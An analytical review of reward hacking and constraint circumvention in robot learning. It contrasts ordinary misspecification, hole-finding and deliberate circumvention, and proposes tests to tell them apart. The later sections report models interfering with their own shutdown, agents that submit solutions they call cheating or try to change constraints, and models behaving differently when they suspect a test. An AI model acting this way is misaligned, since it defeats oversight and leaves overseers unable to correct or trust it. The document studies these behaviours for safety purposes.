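In a better-known case, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*). The arm would very rarely stack the bricks by chance, so they also rewarded progress. The arm received a reward of 0.125 per step for having its fingers near the brick, 0.25 for holding it at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 once the bricks were stacked.

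While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues ran into three unexpected failures. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it held the brick without stacking it, because letting go meant losing the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In the third, it flipped the brick over, because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. They don't say which point, but one on the underside, for example, would rise when the brick turned over.

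The flip is a clear case of a policy exploiting a badly written reward. However, Popov and colleagues list the failures without giving their order and don't say that any of them followed a fix, so the flip isn't a documented case of a policy working around one.

The failure to stack is a different kind of problem, because the reward already favored stacking. Suppose 100 steps remain and letting go of the brick means 10 steps without reward. Ignoring discounting, holding the brick earns 25 and stacking it earns 90. The arm had presumably found stacking too rarely to learn this. A penalty for holding the brick too long might still have helped.

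### A leg that would not lift

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account, following one simulated humanoid through 13,500 rounds of training. At one stage the robot had to copy a motion that involved standing on one leg, but it kept both feet on the floor. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration. Each shifted the quantity it targeted, but none got the robot to stand on one leg.

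The seven attempts failed because of the motion Bora had asked for, not because the policy kept finding ways around the penalties. In the lifted pose, the robot's centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of its supporting foot, so it was bound to fall over. Tilting the supporting leg by 20 degrees reduced this distance to 2 cm. The robot then kept its lifted foot off the ground for the whole motion by playing the motion back, without a learned policy.

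One case from the same work looks more like a workaround. During training, a measure of foot height reached 61–69% of its target, but the policy did not lift a foot when Bora switched off its random exploration. The exploration noise, about 40 degrees at the ankles and only 6 at the hips, was tipping a loaded foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass. If the reward also included foot height, it would have encouraged the policy to keep the ankle noise large. Bora then counted height only while the foot pressed on the floor with less than 1 newton, which rules out tipping.

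Other fixes simply worked. The humanoid crept forward when told to stand still, because its reward for matching the commanded speed was

$$e^{-v^2/\sigma^2}$$

with $\sigma = 0.5$ m/s. This barely changes near zero, and a robot drifting at 0.2 m/s still gets 85% of it. If creeping forward helps the robot balance and so adds 0.4 of reward per m/s, the best speed is about 0.05 m/s. Bora added a penalty proportional to speed, with a weight of 1.5, that applies only when the command is to stand still. Standing still is then better than creeping as long as the benefit of creeping is below 1.5 per m/s. The measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s. This penalty targets the drift itself, however the robot produces it, so it leaves no similar way of drifting unpenalized.

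### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now run much of this loop. In Eureka, a model writes several reward functions, a training algorithm produces a policy for each, and the model revises the best reward function after seeing the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* illustrates one run in which the task was to press a button. The best of eight reward functions produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

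The benchmark compares six such methods in simulation and finds diminishing returns from further rounds, which it attributes to later rounds mostly adjusting the weights of existing terms. Adjusting weights can help when a term measures the right thing but has too little weight, as in the rounds that Kim and colleagues logged, but not when no term measures the harm.

Such harms have occurred. On two tasks in which a humanoid has to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and two of the benchmark's creators judged all nine unnatural. The creators then wrote simple programs that made the humanoid hop backward or rock in place, and these scored about as well. In a task where a robot scratches a patient's itch, one high-scoring policy pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. These cases show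 gaps in hand-written rewards, but the benchmark describes no earlier penalty that the policies had worked around.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines repairs more closely, mostly in small grid worlds where an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The language model's rewards often let the agent accumulate bonuses without finishing the task. If holding the key earns a bonus at every step, for example, the agent may do better by keeping the key than by using it. After a short training run, automatic checks tested for such faults, and the language model received a warning and rewrote the reward, up to three times.

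On one task this produced a 97.6% success rate, compared with 2.3% without any added reward, so the repairs evidently converged on that task. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the repairs. Giving the model a fixed list of common faults recovered much of the gain, and when Wang and colleagues gave the one-shot and repaired versions the same initial guidance, none of six comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple tests. Their checks also misfired on simulated running robots, which have no simple success signal, and made the feedback worse.

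*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) automates the correction differently, by collecting preferences between the behavior of a policy trained on the flawed reward and a reference policy, then changing the reward only where it wrongly gave a high score. This method is closer to Armstrong's idea of learning from patches, and it did substantially better than the alternatives on standard reward-hacking benchmarks.

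### Standard lists and their limits

People reuse reward lists from one robot to another, which they couldn't do if every fix opened a new loophole. *Shape Your Body* (2026) uses one list of 23 terms for robots with many different bodies, averaging the joint and foot terms so that extra legs don't change their scale. *ROOT* (2026), which has a language model write rewards for a four-legged robot, requires the model to include five standard terms, among them body height and foot spacing.

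Lists of reward terms seem to be getting longer. Kim and colleagues count 6 terms in a 2020 paper on legged robots and 14 in one from 2023. But the tasks have also become harder, and authors count terms differently, so this is weak evidence that designers are endlessly patching their rewards.

Reward weights transfer between robots less well than reward terms do. Kim and colleagues tuned a twelve-term reward for their robot Raibo, then used it on ANYmal C, which has about twice the mass. ANYmal C followed commands poorly and held its joints at odd angles, because the term meant to keep them near their normal position was now too weak.

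Removing an inherited term can also reveal what it was doing. Bora dropped a penalty on waist rotation because it came from a robot that turns differently. The humanoid then walked with its waist twisted to the 45-degree stop on every step. This policy logged a higher reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%), so the usual statistics did not reveal the problem. In the final version, the robot receives a target angle for its waist and earns reward for matching it.

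### Constraints in place of penalties

Kim and colleagues replaced most of the penalties with 11 constraints and kept only three reward terms, for following commands, using little torque and acting smoothly. They trained seven robots this way in simulation, six with four legs and one with two, ranging from 11 to 135 kilograms. Apart from an automatic correction for mass, they changed only the weight on the torque term between robots. They ran two of the robots on real hills, stairs and slippery ground.

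This does reduce tuning, but not quite to one adjustment per robot. They also changed the limits on body height, foot clearance and foot height to suit each robot's size, and set the two-legged robot's hip range by watching videos of it. The list has 14 terms in total, no fewer than the reward-only version, so although a constraint is easier to set than a weight, someone still has to think of each one.

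The choice of algorithm also affected how close the robots came to each limit. With the log barrier that Kim and colleagues used, Raibo averaged 0.15 m/s under a contact speed limit of 0.2 m/s. With a penalty that drops to zero once the policy is within the limit, the robot averaged 0.20 m/s. The barrier version also earned more reward, despite staying further below the limit.

Chane-Sane and colleagues use a simpler method. Whenever the robot violates a constraint, training scales down all the reward it would earn from that moment on by a factor of $1-\delta$, where

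$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i \,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}}\right)$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the size of the violation, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations, and $p_i$ is a cap on the reduction in future reward. With a cap of 0.25, a violation half as large as $c_i^{\max}$ reduces future reward by 12.5%. Because the formula takes only the largest value, a second, smaller violation in the same step does not reduce it further.

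In simulation on flat ground, this method broke the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for an existing constrained method, and earned about 15% more reward. Chane-Sane and colleagues also say that constraints greatly simplify reward design, but they don't count tuning rounds. Kim and colleagues' small example is therefore the only direct comparison of the two approaches here.

Tests on a real robot show that a rule suited to one setting can cause failures in another. To make the robot walk naturally, Chane-Sane and colleagues required it to keep its body level and its hips within a narrow range, but only on flat ground. It got over stairs, a slope and a high platform in 79.4% of attempts. When the same rules applied everywhere, success fell to 34.4%, because a robot can't climb a platform as tall as itself with a level body. Even with the rules limited to flat ground, the robot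 often would not climb stairs sideways, succeeding in 42.5% of attempts. The constraints forbid nothing closely resembling this new fault.

### The missing reward versions

These cases include many unrelated faults, some gaps in the original reward and hardly any clear workarounds. Workarounds may be rare in robotics, or they may seldom be published. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on self-driving cars. For eight of them, the researchers described how they had designed their rewards, and all had used trial and error. Yet only one of the ten papers fully specified even its final reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run.

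Published accounts can understate or overstate how often penalties lead to workarounds. A paper that lists only its twelve final terms omits any workaround that the ninth term produced and the tenth suppressed. It also doesn't show which penalties worked the first time, whereas a workaround such as a robot arm flipping a brick makes a memorable video. The number of terms doesn't show how many rounds of revision a team went through, since the team can copy a long list from earlier work.

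A useful record would include every version of the reward, the fault that prompted each change, and several policies trained under each version. It would also include measurements of the same harms throughout, even those that no term yet penalized. Researchers could then check each new fault in three ways. If the fault was already there before the fix, as the sliding feet were, the fix didn't cause it. If it also appears when they retrain under the old reward with different random seeds, it may be due to chance. If it is a workaround, it should do the same harm as the old behavior and earn almost as much under the old reward, because the fix didn't change the reward for any behavior except the one it penalized.

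Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a policy for flat ground in about an hour on one graphics processor. At that rate, training five policies on each of ten reward versions would take only about 50 hours. Wang and colleagues have already released their prompts, generated reward functions and training logs for grid worlds, and a team tuning a walking robot could do the same.

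## Adversarial circumvention or ordinary misspecification

A complete log of reward versions could show that a fix led to a workaround, but not why the workaround arose. For example, a robot arm might push a cup with its forearm after its designers penalize contact with the gripper. It would move the same way whether training found the forearm route by chance or its policy represents the penalty as something to get around.

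### Three explanations for one movement

Ordinary misspecification is a mismatch between what the designers wanted and the reward, cost or model they wrote down. The harm is a by-product and doesn't depend on any constraint. If no reward term covers gearbox wear, a robot arm may wear out its gearbox, and it would do so just as fast if the designers dropped a penalty for touching a cup.

Adversarial circumvention is behavior that a system selects because it defeats a constraint that the system represents as an obstacle. The representation must lead the system to that behavior, since a system may also need to represent a constraint in order to obey it. Policies trained with Saute RL, for example, receive their remaining safety budget as an input and use it to stay within the limit.

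We can call the case between these two hole-finding. Training keeps some behaviors only because they avoid triggering a penalty or produce a misleading measurement, even though the policy represents neither the penalty nor anyone's intent. The gripper route earned 10 points before the penalty, and the forearm route earns 9.5. So if the designers remove the penalty and retrain, the arm should go back to using its gripper, whereas the gearbox would keep wearing out.

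Every hole in a safety rule is a misspecification in the broad sense, because the rule fails to cover something. In hole-finding, unlike ordinary misspecification, the behavior exists because of the gap. Circumvention doesn't require a gap in the wording, since a robot arm could defeat a perfectly written rule by breaking the sensor that enforces it.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, using a regulator who has a goal $G$ but can act only on a proxy $M$. In robot learning, the designers are the regulator and the written reward or cost is the proxy.

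In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus noise:

$$M = G + \varepsilon$$

Selecting policies with high $M$ also tends to select those with high $\varepsilon$. If $G$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread, policies with $M = 2$ have an average true value $G$ of 1. Similarly, training in an inaccurate simulator can select policies whose cost the simulator underestimates.

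In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the system outside the range where anyone checked the proxy. A simplified model may leave out terms that matter only at extremes, like the linear motor model that overestimates torque at high running speeds. Or the process may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an account of agents that are part of the world they act on, describes this as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be sharp. In regressional Goodhart, designers can estimate the ordinary noise and discount for it.

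Causal Goodhart occurs when an action changes a measurement without changing what it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters grades, which does not improve learning. The simulated arm did something similar when it flipped a brick to raise the brick's measured height.

These three mechanisms need only one optimizer. Adversarial Goodhart also needs an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's, and Manheim and Garrabrant use the term for two quite different situations. In what they call adversarial misalignment, the agent acts knowing how the regulator will use the metric. In a cobra effect, the regulator's incentive gives the agent a reason to raise the metric, and the agent does so in a way the regulator overlooked. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them.

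In a cobra effect, the agent's new goal can be written as its old goal plus the regulator's metric. A policy trained from scratch has no old goal, so the metric is its whole goal, which fits the forearm route well. But the cobra breeders knew what the payments were for, and the forearm policy doesn't have to know what its metric is for. Hole-finding is therefore a cobra effect without the breeders' understanding, and only adversarial misalignment matches circumvention as defined here. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, makes the related complaint that the adversarial category is extremely broad compared with the others and needs subdividing.

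*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied language models, used a narrower definition that requires the policy to actively manipulate the proxy. According to the paper, its own models were too weak to do this, but later ones might be able to.

### Whether the cause matters

A person struck by the forearm is hurt equally badly whichever of the three explanations is true. One could conclude that safety engineers should list the harms, measure them, and keep the robot from causing them, without studying the policy's inner workings. This approach has a practical advantage, because counting broken cups is easier than establishing what a neural network represents.

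The usual reply is that the remedies differ. Suppose the designers film the table with a ceiling camera and never use the footage in training. If the cause is misspecification or hole-finding, the footage remains good evidence, because training could not have selected for behavior that only looks safe on this camera. The designers can add the missing penalty and use the footage to check whether it worked. If the cause is hole-finding, they should also expect more holes to be exploited with a larger network or a longer training run, so they should penalize the cup's movement itself instead of each route to it.

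If the system is circumventing the constraint, the footage becomes doubtful evidence. A system that learns about the camera might leave the cup alone only while the camera can see it. The designers would then need checks that the system can't detect or influence, and they might reasonably stop using it. Wrongly assuming circumvention also wastes effort, for example on hiding a rule from a network that has no way to read it.

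Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* similarly distinguishes two kinds of risk in language models: accident risk, in which ambiguous instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended, and misalignment, in which the model pursues its own agenda.

Someone should switch the robot off just as quickly whatever the cause, but the cause affects what they should change before switching it back on and which tests they can trust afterward.

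### Tests that could tell them apart

Each explanation predicts something different when researchers change the constraint, the monitoring or the rewards.

| Change | Ordinary misspecification | Hole-finding | Adversarial circumvention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the constraint | Harm stays the same | Behavior shifts to the new gap after retraining | Behavior shifts as soon as the system learns of the move |
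| Change the monitoring | No effect | No effect, unless training linked a visible cue to penalties | More violations when the system believes nobody is checking |
| Make defeating the constraint cost more than it earns | System leaves the constraint alone | Behavior disappears after retraining | Behavior may continue |
| Repair the gap | Harm ends if the repair covers it | New gap appears after further training, if one exists | New gap appears at once, if one exists |

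None of these tests is decisive by itself. When researchers change a constraint, the system must have some way to detect the change. A motor policy whose only inputs are distances and joint speeds will not respond to a rule that changes only on paper, and its failure to respond is little evidence of what it learned from the old rule.

The monitoring test can also give a false positive. Suppose a lamp is on during half of the training runs and the designers apply the cup penalty only in those runs. An ordinary policy will learn to avoid the cup when the lamp is on and push it when the lamp is off, without representing that anyone is watching. A fair test needs a sign of monitoring that training never linked to a penalty, such as a written notice to a language model.

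As an example of the reward test, suppose the arm can knock the contact sensor loose but loses 2 points for the time this takes. It can then use its gripper freely and earn 10 points per delivery instead of 9.5. Over ten deliveries, breaking the sensor gains 5 points and loses 2, so reward-seeking alone could explain it. Over three deliveries, it gains only 1.5 points, less than the 2 it loses. If a policy trained on three-delivery runs still reliably broke the sensor, reward alone would be hard to accept as the explanation. Leaving the sensor alone doesn't rule out circumvention, though, because a system may work around a constraint only when doing so increases its reward.

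A quick response to a repair can also have an innocent explanation. If the designers bolt a rail in front of the cup and the arm immediately reaches over it, the policy may just be good at avoiding obstacles. Researchers should compare how quickly the arm gets past this rail with how quickly it gets past one that protects nothing.

### The hand in front of the camera

The robot example that people most often describe as deception comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI described the policy as tricking its evaluators.

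The training method shows how this could happen without any intent to deceive. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe it in detail, though the grasping example appears only in OpenAI's announcement. People watch two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and pick the better one. A neural network learns a reward $\hat r$ that predicts their choices:

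$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r_1}}{e^{\sum \hat r_1} + e^{\sum \hat r_2}}$$

The sums run over the steps in each clip. The policy then learns to maximize the predicted reward, using standard reinforcement learning.

If people can't tell a real grasp from a hand hovering in front of the object, they pick each clip half the time, and the formula gives both the same total reward. Hovering is presumably much easier to learn than grasping, so the policy would learn it first and earn no more reward for grasping. The policy can learn to hover without representing the camera, which can stay in one place throughout, or the people comparing the clips.

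To fix this, OpenAI drew thick white lines in the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. If the lines let people pick the real grasp nine times out of ten, the formula gives the real grasp a total reward about 2.2 higher than the hovering hand ($\ln 9 \approx 2.2$), so training favors the real grasp. OpenAI reports that the lines solved this particular problem and doesn't mention the policy finding another way of fooling the evaluators.

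*AI Deception* (2023), a survey, counts the hand's behavior as deception but says it arose without the AI being explicitly aware of the human evaluator. That describes a policy finding a hole in its objective. Whether the behavior counts as deception depends on whether the word refers to the effect on the viewer or the state of the system. A direct test would have been to move the camera to the other side of the object without retraining. If the hand stayed put, it would have been following a learned position. If it moved into the new line of sight, the policy would have to represent where the camera was.

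### Opening the wrong drawer

Learned reward models have since replaced human evaluators in some robot training, and a similar problem has now appeared on real hardware. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to open the middle drawer. Robometer, a model that scores robot behavior from camera images and an instruction, supplied the reward. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points but also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. With a reward based on the simulator's record of the drawers, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

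They then ran the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials per reward. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. The rate was 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

The explanation doesn't involve the policy's intentions at all. Most failures accomplish very little and get low scores, while opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores about as well as success. If training also penalizes departures from the initial policy, the best new policy changes the probability of each outcome $o$ according to its score:

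$$p_{\text{new}}(o) \propto p_{\text{initial}}(o)\, e^{\text{score}(o)/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization. In simulation, the initial policy succeeded 17% of the time, opened the wrong drawer 14% of the time and failed in other ways 69% of the time. If success and opening the wrong drawer both score 0.6, other failures score 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the formula gives a success rate of about 30% and a wrong-drawer rate of about 25%. Both rates rise because these outcomes replace the lower-scoring failures.

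Luo, Xu and colleagues also used this account to make a correct prediction. In a task where the arm had to stack a particular cube, they predicted which of three object placements would cause problems, using only the initial policy's behavior and scores. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that placement but didn't raise it in the other two.

The repair edits the images that Robometer scores so that every object not named in the instruction appears in its starting position. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no credit. Policies trained with this reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of the real trials, close to the result with the simulator's record. If the policies had been representing the reward model and working against it, the initial scores alone would probably not have predicted the failures so well.

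### The physical evidence under the tests

The table applies the four tests to these two cases and to the main kinds of evidence from earlier sections. A dash means the studies reported no such test.

| Evidence | Constraint moved | Monitoring changed | Reward given up | Gap repaired | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent budgets | Cost followed the limit after retraining | – | – | – | Solving the problem as written |
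| Reliance on filters | – | Unsafe commands continued without the filter | – | Correction penalties reduced reliance after retraining | Misspecification |
| Simulator exploitation | – | – | – | Keeping close to demonstrated behavior helped after retraining | Misspecification, with some hole-finding |
| Overloaded hardware | – | – | – | Penalties on heat, noise or torque peaks helped after retraining | Misspecification |
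| Patching sequences | – | – | – | Many fixes held, and few clear workarounds appeared | Mostly misspecification |
| Hand in front of the camera | – | – | – | Depth lines ended it | Hole-finding |
| Wrong drawer or cube | Failures depended on object placement | – | – | Edited images ended it after retraining | Hole-finding |

A policy whose safety cost equals the limit doesn't really fit any of the three explanations, because it has neither exploited a flaw in the constraint nor violated it. If the designers dislike the result, they set the limit too high or applied it to the wrong quantity.

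Hamilton and colleagues found that some agents relied on a filter, which is the closest result to a test of whether policies behave differently when monitored. But a policy with no memory and no input for the filter's status computes the same command in the same situation whether the filter is on or off, so it can't be adapting its commands to the filter's absence. A policy with memory could in principle detect that its commands were going through uncorrected, so the experiment would be more informative with one.

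Yu and colleagues illustrate simulator exploitation with an arm that has to reach a lightbulb. A barrier blocks the direct path in the real world but is missing from the simulator, so training produces an arm that drives straight at the barrier. The policy can't represent the barrier as an obstacle because it never encountered one in training. Their robot hand that trapped a ball using impossible contact physics is closer to exploiting a loophole, although the loophole was in the simulator and not in a rule.

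The overheated quadrupeds are a clear case of ordinary misspecification because their rewards contained no heat limit to circumvent. Among the cases where a reward was repaired, the clearest example of a policy finding a loophole is the simulated humanoid whose ankle noise raised its measured foot height. This behavior took further training to develop.

The empty cells are the weakest part of this assessment. Researchers nearly always repaired a gap and retrained the policy, which lets the training algorithm find any new route around the constraint, so finding a gap and circumventing the constraint look alike. The case against circumvention here is mostly that simpler explanations are sufficient and that many of these policies have no obvious way to sense the rule they would have to defeat.

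### Robots directed by language models

A robot directed by a language model can sense a rule, because the model can read the rule, reason about it and predict what will happen if it breaks it. Researchers can often read at least part of that reasoning. The model's behavior may be spontaneous (arising during ordinary work), prompted by someone who asks for a harmful act, or staged by researchers who build a conflict to see what the model does.

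Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave harmful instructions to models that controlled a real two-armed robot. Six models refused 72% of the requests sent as text, but refused in only 18% of 612 trials when they saw camera images and commanded the position of the grippers. The instructions asked for the harmful behavior, and no model had to circumvent anything to comply.

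The transcripts are more useful here than the refusal rate because they show that very similar behavior had several causes. Most often, the model misidentified the object and did not recognize a hazard. In other trials, it named the object correctly but didn't work out the consequences. In the 174 runs where a model agreed to put a can of compressed air on a burner, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models raise these dangers in text. In a few trials, a model correctly identified a doll and stabbed it as instructed, although it had refused the same request in every text sample.

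*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) instead used harmless-sounding instructions and hid the danger in the scene. In one task, a model must put away a knife, but the only free surface is a child's toy box. Six models each attempted eleven such tasks, both as questions in a chat and while controlling a simulated arm. Unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the arm. The three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, accounted for the increase.

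Across all settings, these models flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of unsafe episodes. This is very different from a motor policy knocking over a vase it has never learned to value, but it still isn't circumvention. In one episode, a model noted that mixing two liquids would release a toxic gas, mixed them because the operator had asked, and said so in its report. It put the instruction ahead of safety and did not try to hide this.

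Two other results support the same conclusion. When Alt added a safe way to do the task, unsafe actions fell from 40% to 25% in the settings where the model controlled a robot step by step. A model acting mainly to finish the task would often take the safe option, which would be of no use to a model acting to defeat a safety rule. Most of the models that first declined but gave in when the operator pushed back did so after a simple reassurance that contained no new information about the hazard.

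*SayDo* also has some evidence on monitoring. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. Circumvention would produce a difference in this direction. However, Alt didn't assign suspicion at random. A model may suspect a test mostly when the hazard is obvious, and an obvious hazard is also easier to refuse. In one episode the model concluded that it was in a test and was probably expected to go ahead, so it did. A better experiment would randomly tell the model that someone is or isn't reviewing its actions, with everything else the same.

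These cases are staged, since Alt built the scenes and scripted the operator's replies, but the instructions resemble ordinary requests. The reasoning traces are also incomplete for some models and may not show how a model reached its decision.

Outsiders can also make a robot behave dangerously. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes attacks in which people manipulated robots controlled by language models into harmful physical actions, so any circumvention in these cases came from the attackers.

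### A staged shutdown

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports the closest thing to circumvention on a real robot. A language model patrolling a room with a robot dog interfered with its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. The researchers staged the conflict between patrolling and shutdown, and explicit instructions to allow shutdown made the interference less common.

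Google DeepMind's investigation of a similar conflict in software is a good model for separating the explanations. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems, and partway through it learned that its next request would shut it down. With no instructions about shutdown, it complied immediately in only 7% of runs. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Immediate compliance |
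|---|---|
| Tell the model in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Say that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Also say that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Move the shutdown to after the task | 100% |

If the model had placed a high value on its own survival, it should have complied less when threatened with replacement and kept resisting when the shutdown was moved to the end of the task. Google DeepMind therefore attributes the behavior to unclear priorities. This explanation may not fit every model. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that behavior depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, but that some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

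Misspecified instructions can lead a model to circumvent a constraint. A model that reasons that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and then acts to prevent shutdown, fits the definition of circumvention even if an ambiguous instruction led it to rank the task first. A designer can fix this problem with a clearer instruction, which wouldn't work on a system that valued defeating the constraint for its own sake.

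A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that the model's reasoning is still worrying because being shut down hinders almost any task. Clear instructions might prevent this form of interference but not many others, much as a penalty on the gripper does not constrain the forearm. One of the researchers replied that instruction-following and the goal of finishing a specific task fully explain the results, and that the case is no longer evidence of a general drive toward self-preservation. They agree about what the model did but disagree about how broadly its reasoning would generalize as models become more capable.

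### Language models that build robot policies

Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, now train robot policies too. They have more opportunities than a motor policy to interfere with a constraint, because they may be able to edit the code that enforces it. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) let such agents improve policies on real robots for tasks like inserting pins and cutting zip ties. If a robot left its permitted region, the attempt counted as a failure and the robot reset itself. The agents helped write the safety limits and the success checks, but nobody could change either once policy training began.

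The agents were doing ordinary work, so any circumvention would have been spontaneous. The main results cover success rates and robot and compute use, and describe no attempt to get around the limits. That is only weak evidence that agents wouldn't try, because fixed limits leave little to tamper with. One success check for zip ties uses two camera views to avoid false positives, a setup that would also have exposed the hand that hovered in front of the object.

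Language-model agents often fail at robot tasks for more mundane reasons than adversarial circumvention. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) compared every failed trial with the final simulated state and the code that judged success. It attributed fewer than half of the failures to the agent, and those mostly involved physically handling objects. In some of the others, the code required a number that the instruction never gave, or implemented a different reading of an ambiguous instruction from the agent's. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), cites a separate analysis in which about a quarter of failed episodes had a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

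Anyone who suspects circumvention should therefore check first that the system had a clear statement of the rule, and then check how reliable the judge is. Li and colleagues report that the best of thirteen automated failure detectors had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77. This measure averages accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, and guessing would score 0.5. A policy trained against such an unreliable judge could learn to exploit many of its errors without representing any of them.

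### What software agents have that motor policies lack

Software agents provide the clearest evidence that a system can represent a rule and break it anyway. *Tmax* (2026) reports an agent that described its own solution as cheating in its reasoning, then submitted it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models exploited flaws in their tasks at rates from 0% to 13.9%, and some tried to change the constraints.

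The motor policies in earlier sections lack most of what makes this evidence convincing. The software agent could read its task, had learned from human writing what cheating is, and left a written record of its reasoning before it acted. A walking policy typically receives only joint angles, speeds and a commanded direction. It produces no text that could describe a hot gait as cheating. It has no file to edit, and it can't detect a change to the rule unless the designers give it an input that describes the rule.

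A language-model agent can also switch strategies within a single task, because it can read about a repair and think of an alternative. A motor policy can switch only among responses it learned in training. If a motor policy changes strategy immediately after a repair, that is therefore much stronger evidence of circumvention than the same change in a language-model agent, which might simply be solving the task it now has.

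Learned robot policies can still exploit a flawed measure, because this requires only the flaw and an optimizer that searches widely enough. A robot may also combine a language model that chooses the next subtask with a motor policy that carries it out. If such a robot pushes the cup with its forearm, researchers should test the two parts separately. They could give the language model a new written rule and see whether its plan changes, then give the motor policy the same subtask under the old and new rules. If the plan changes but the motor policy's behavior does not, any representation of the rule is in the language model.
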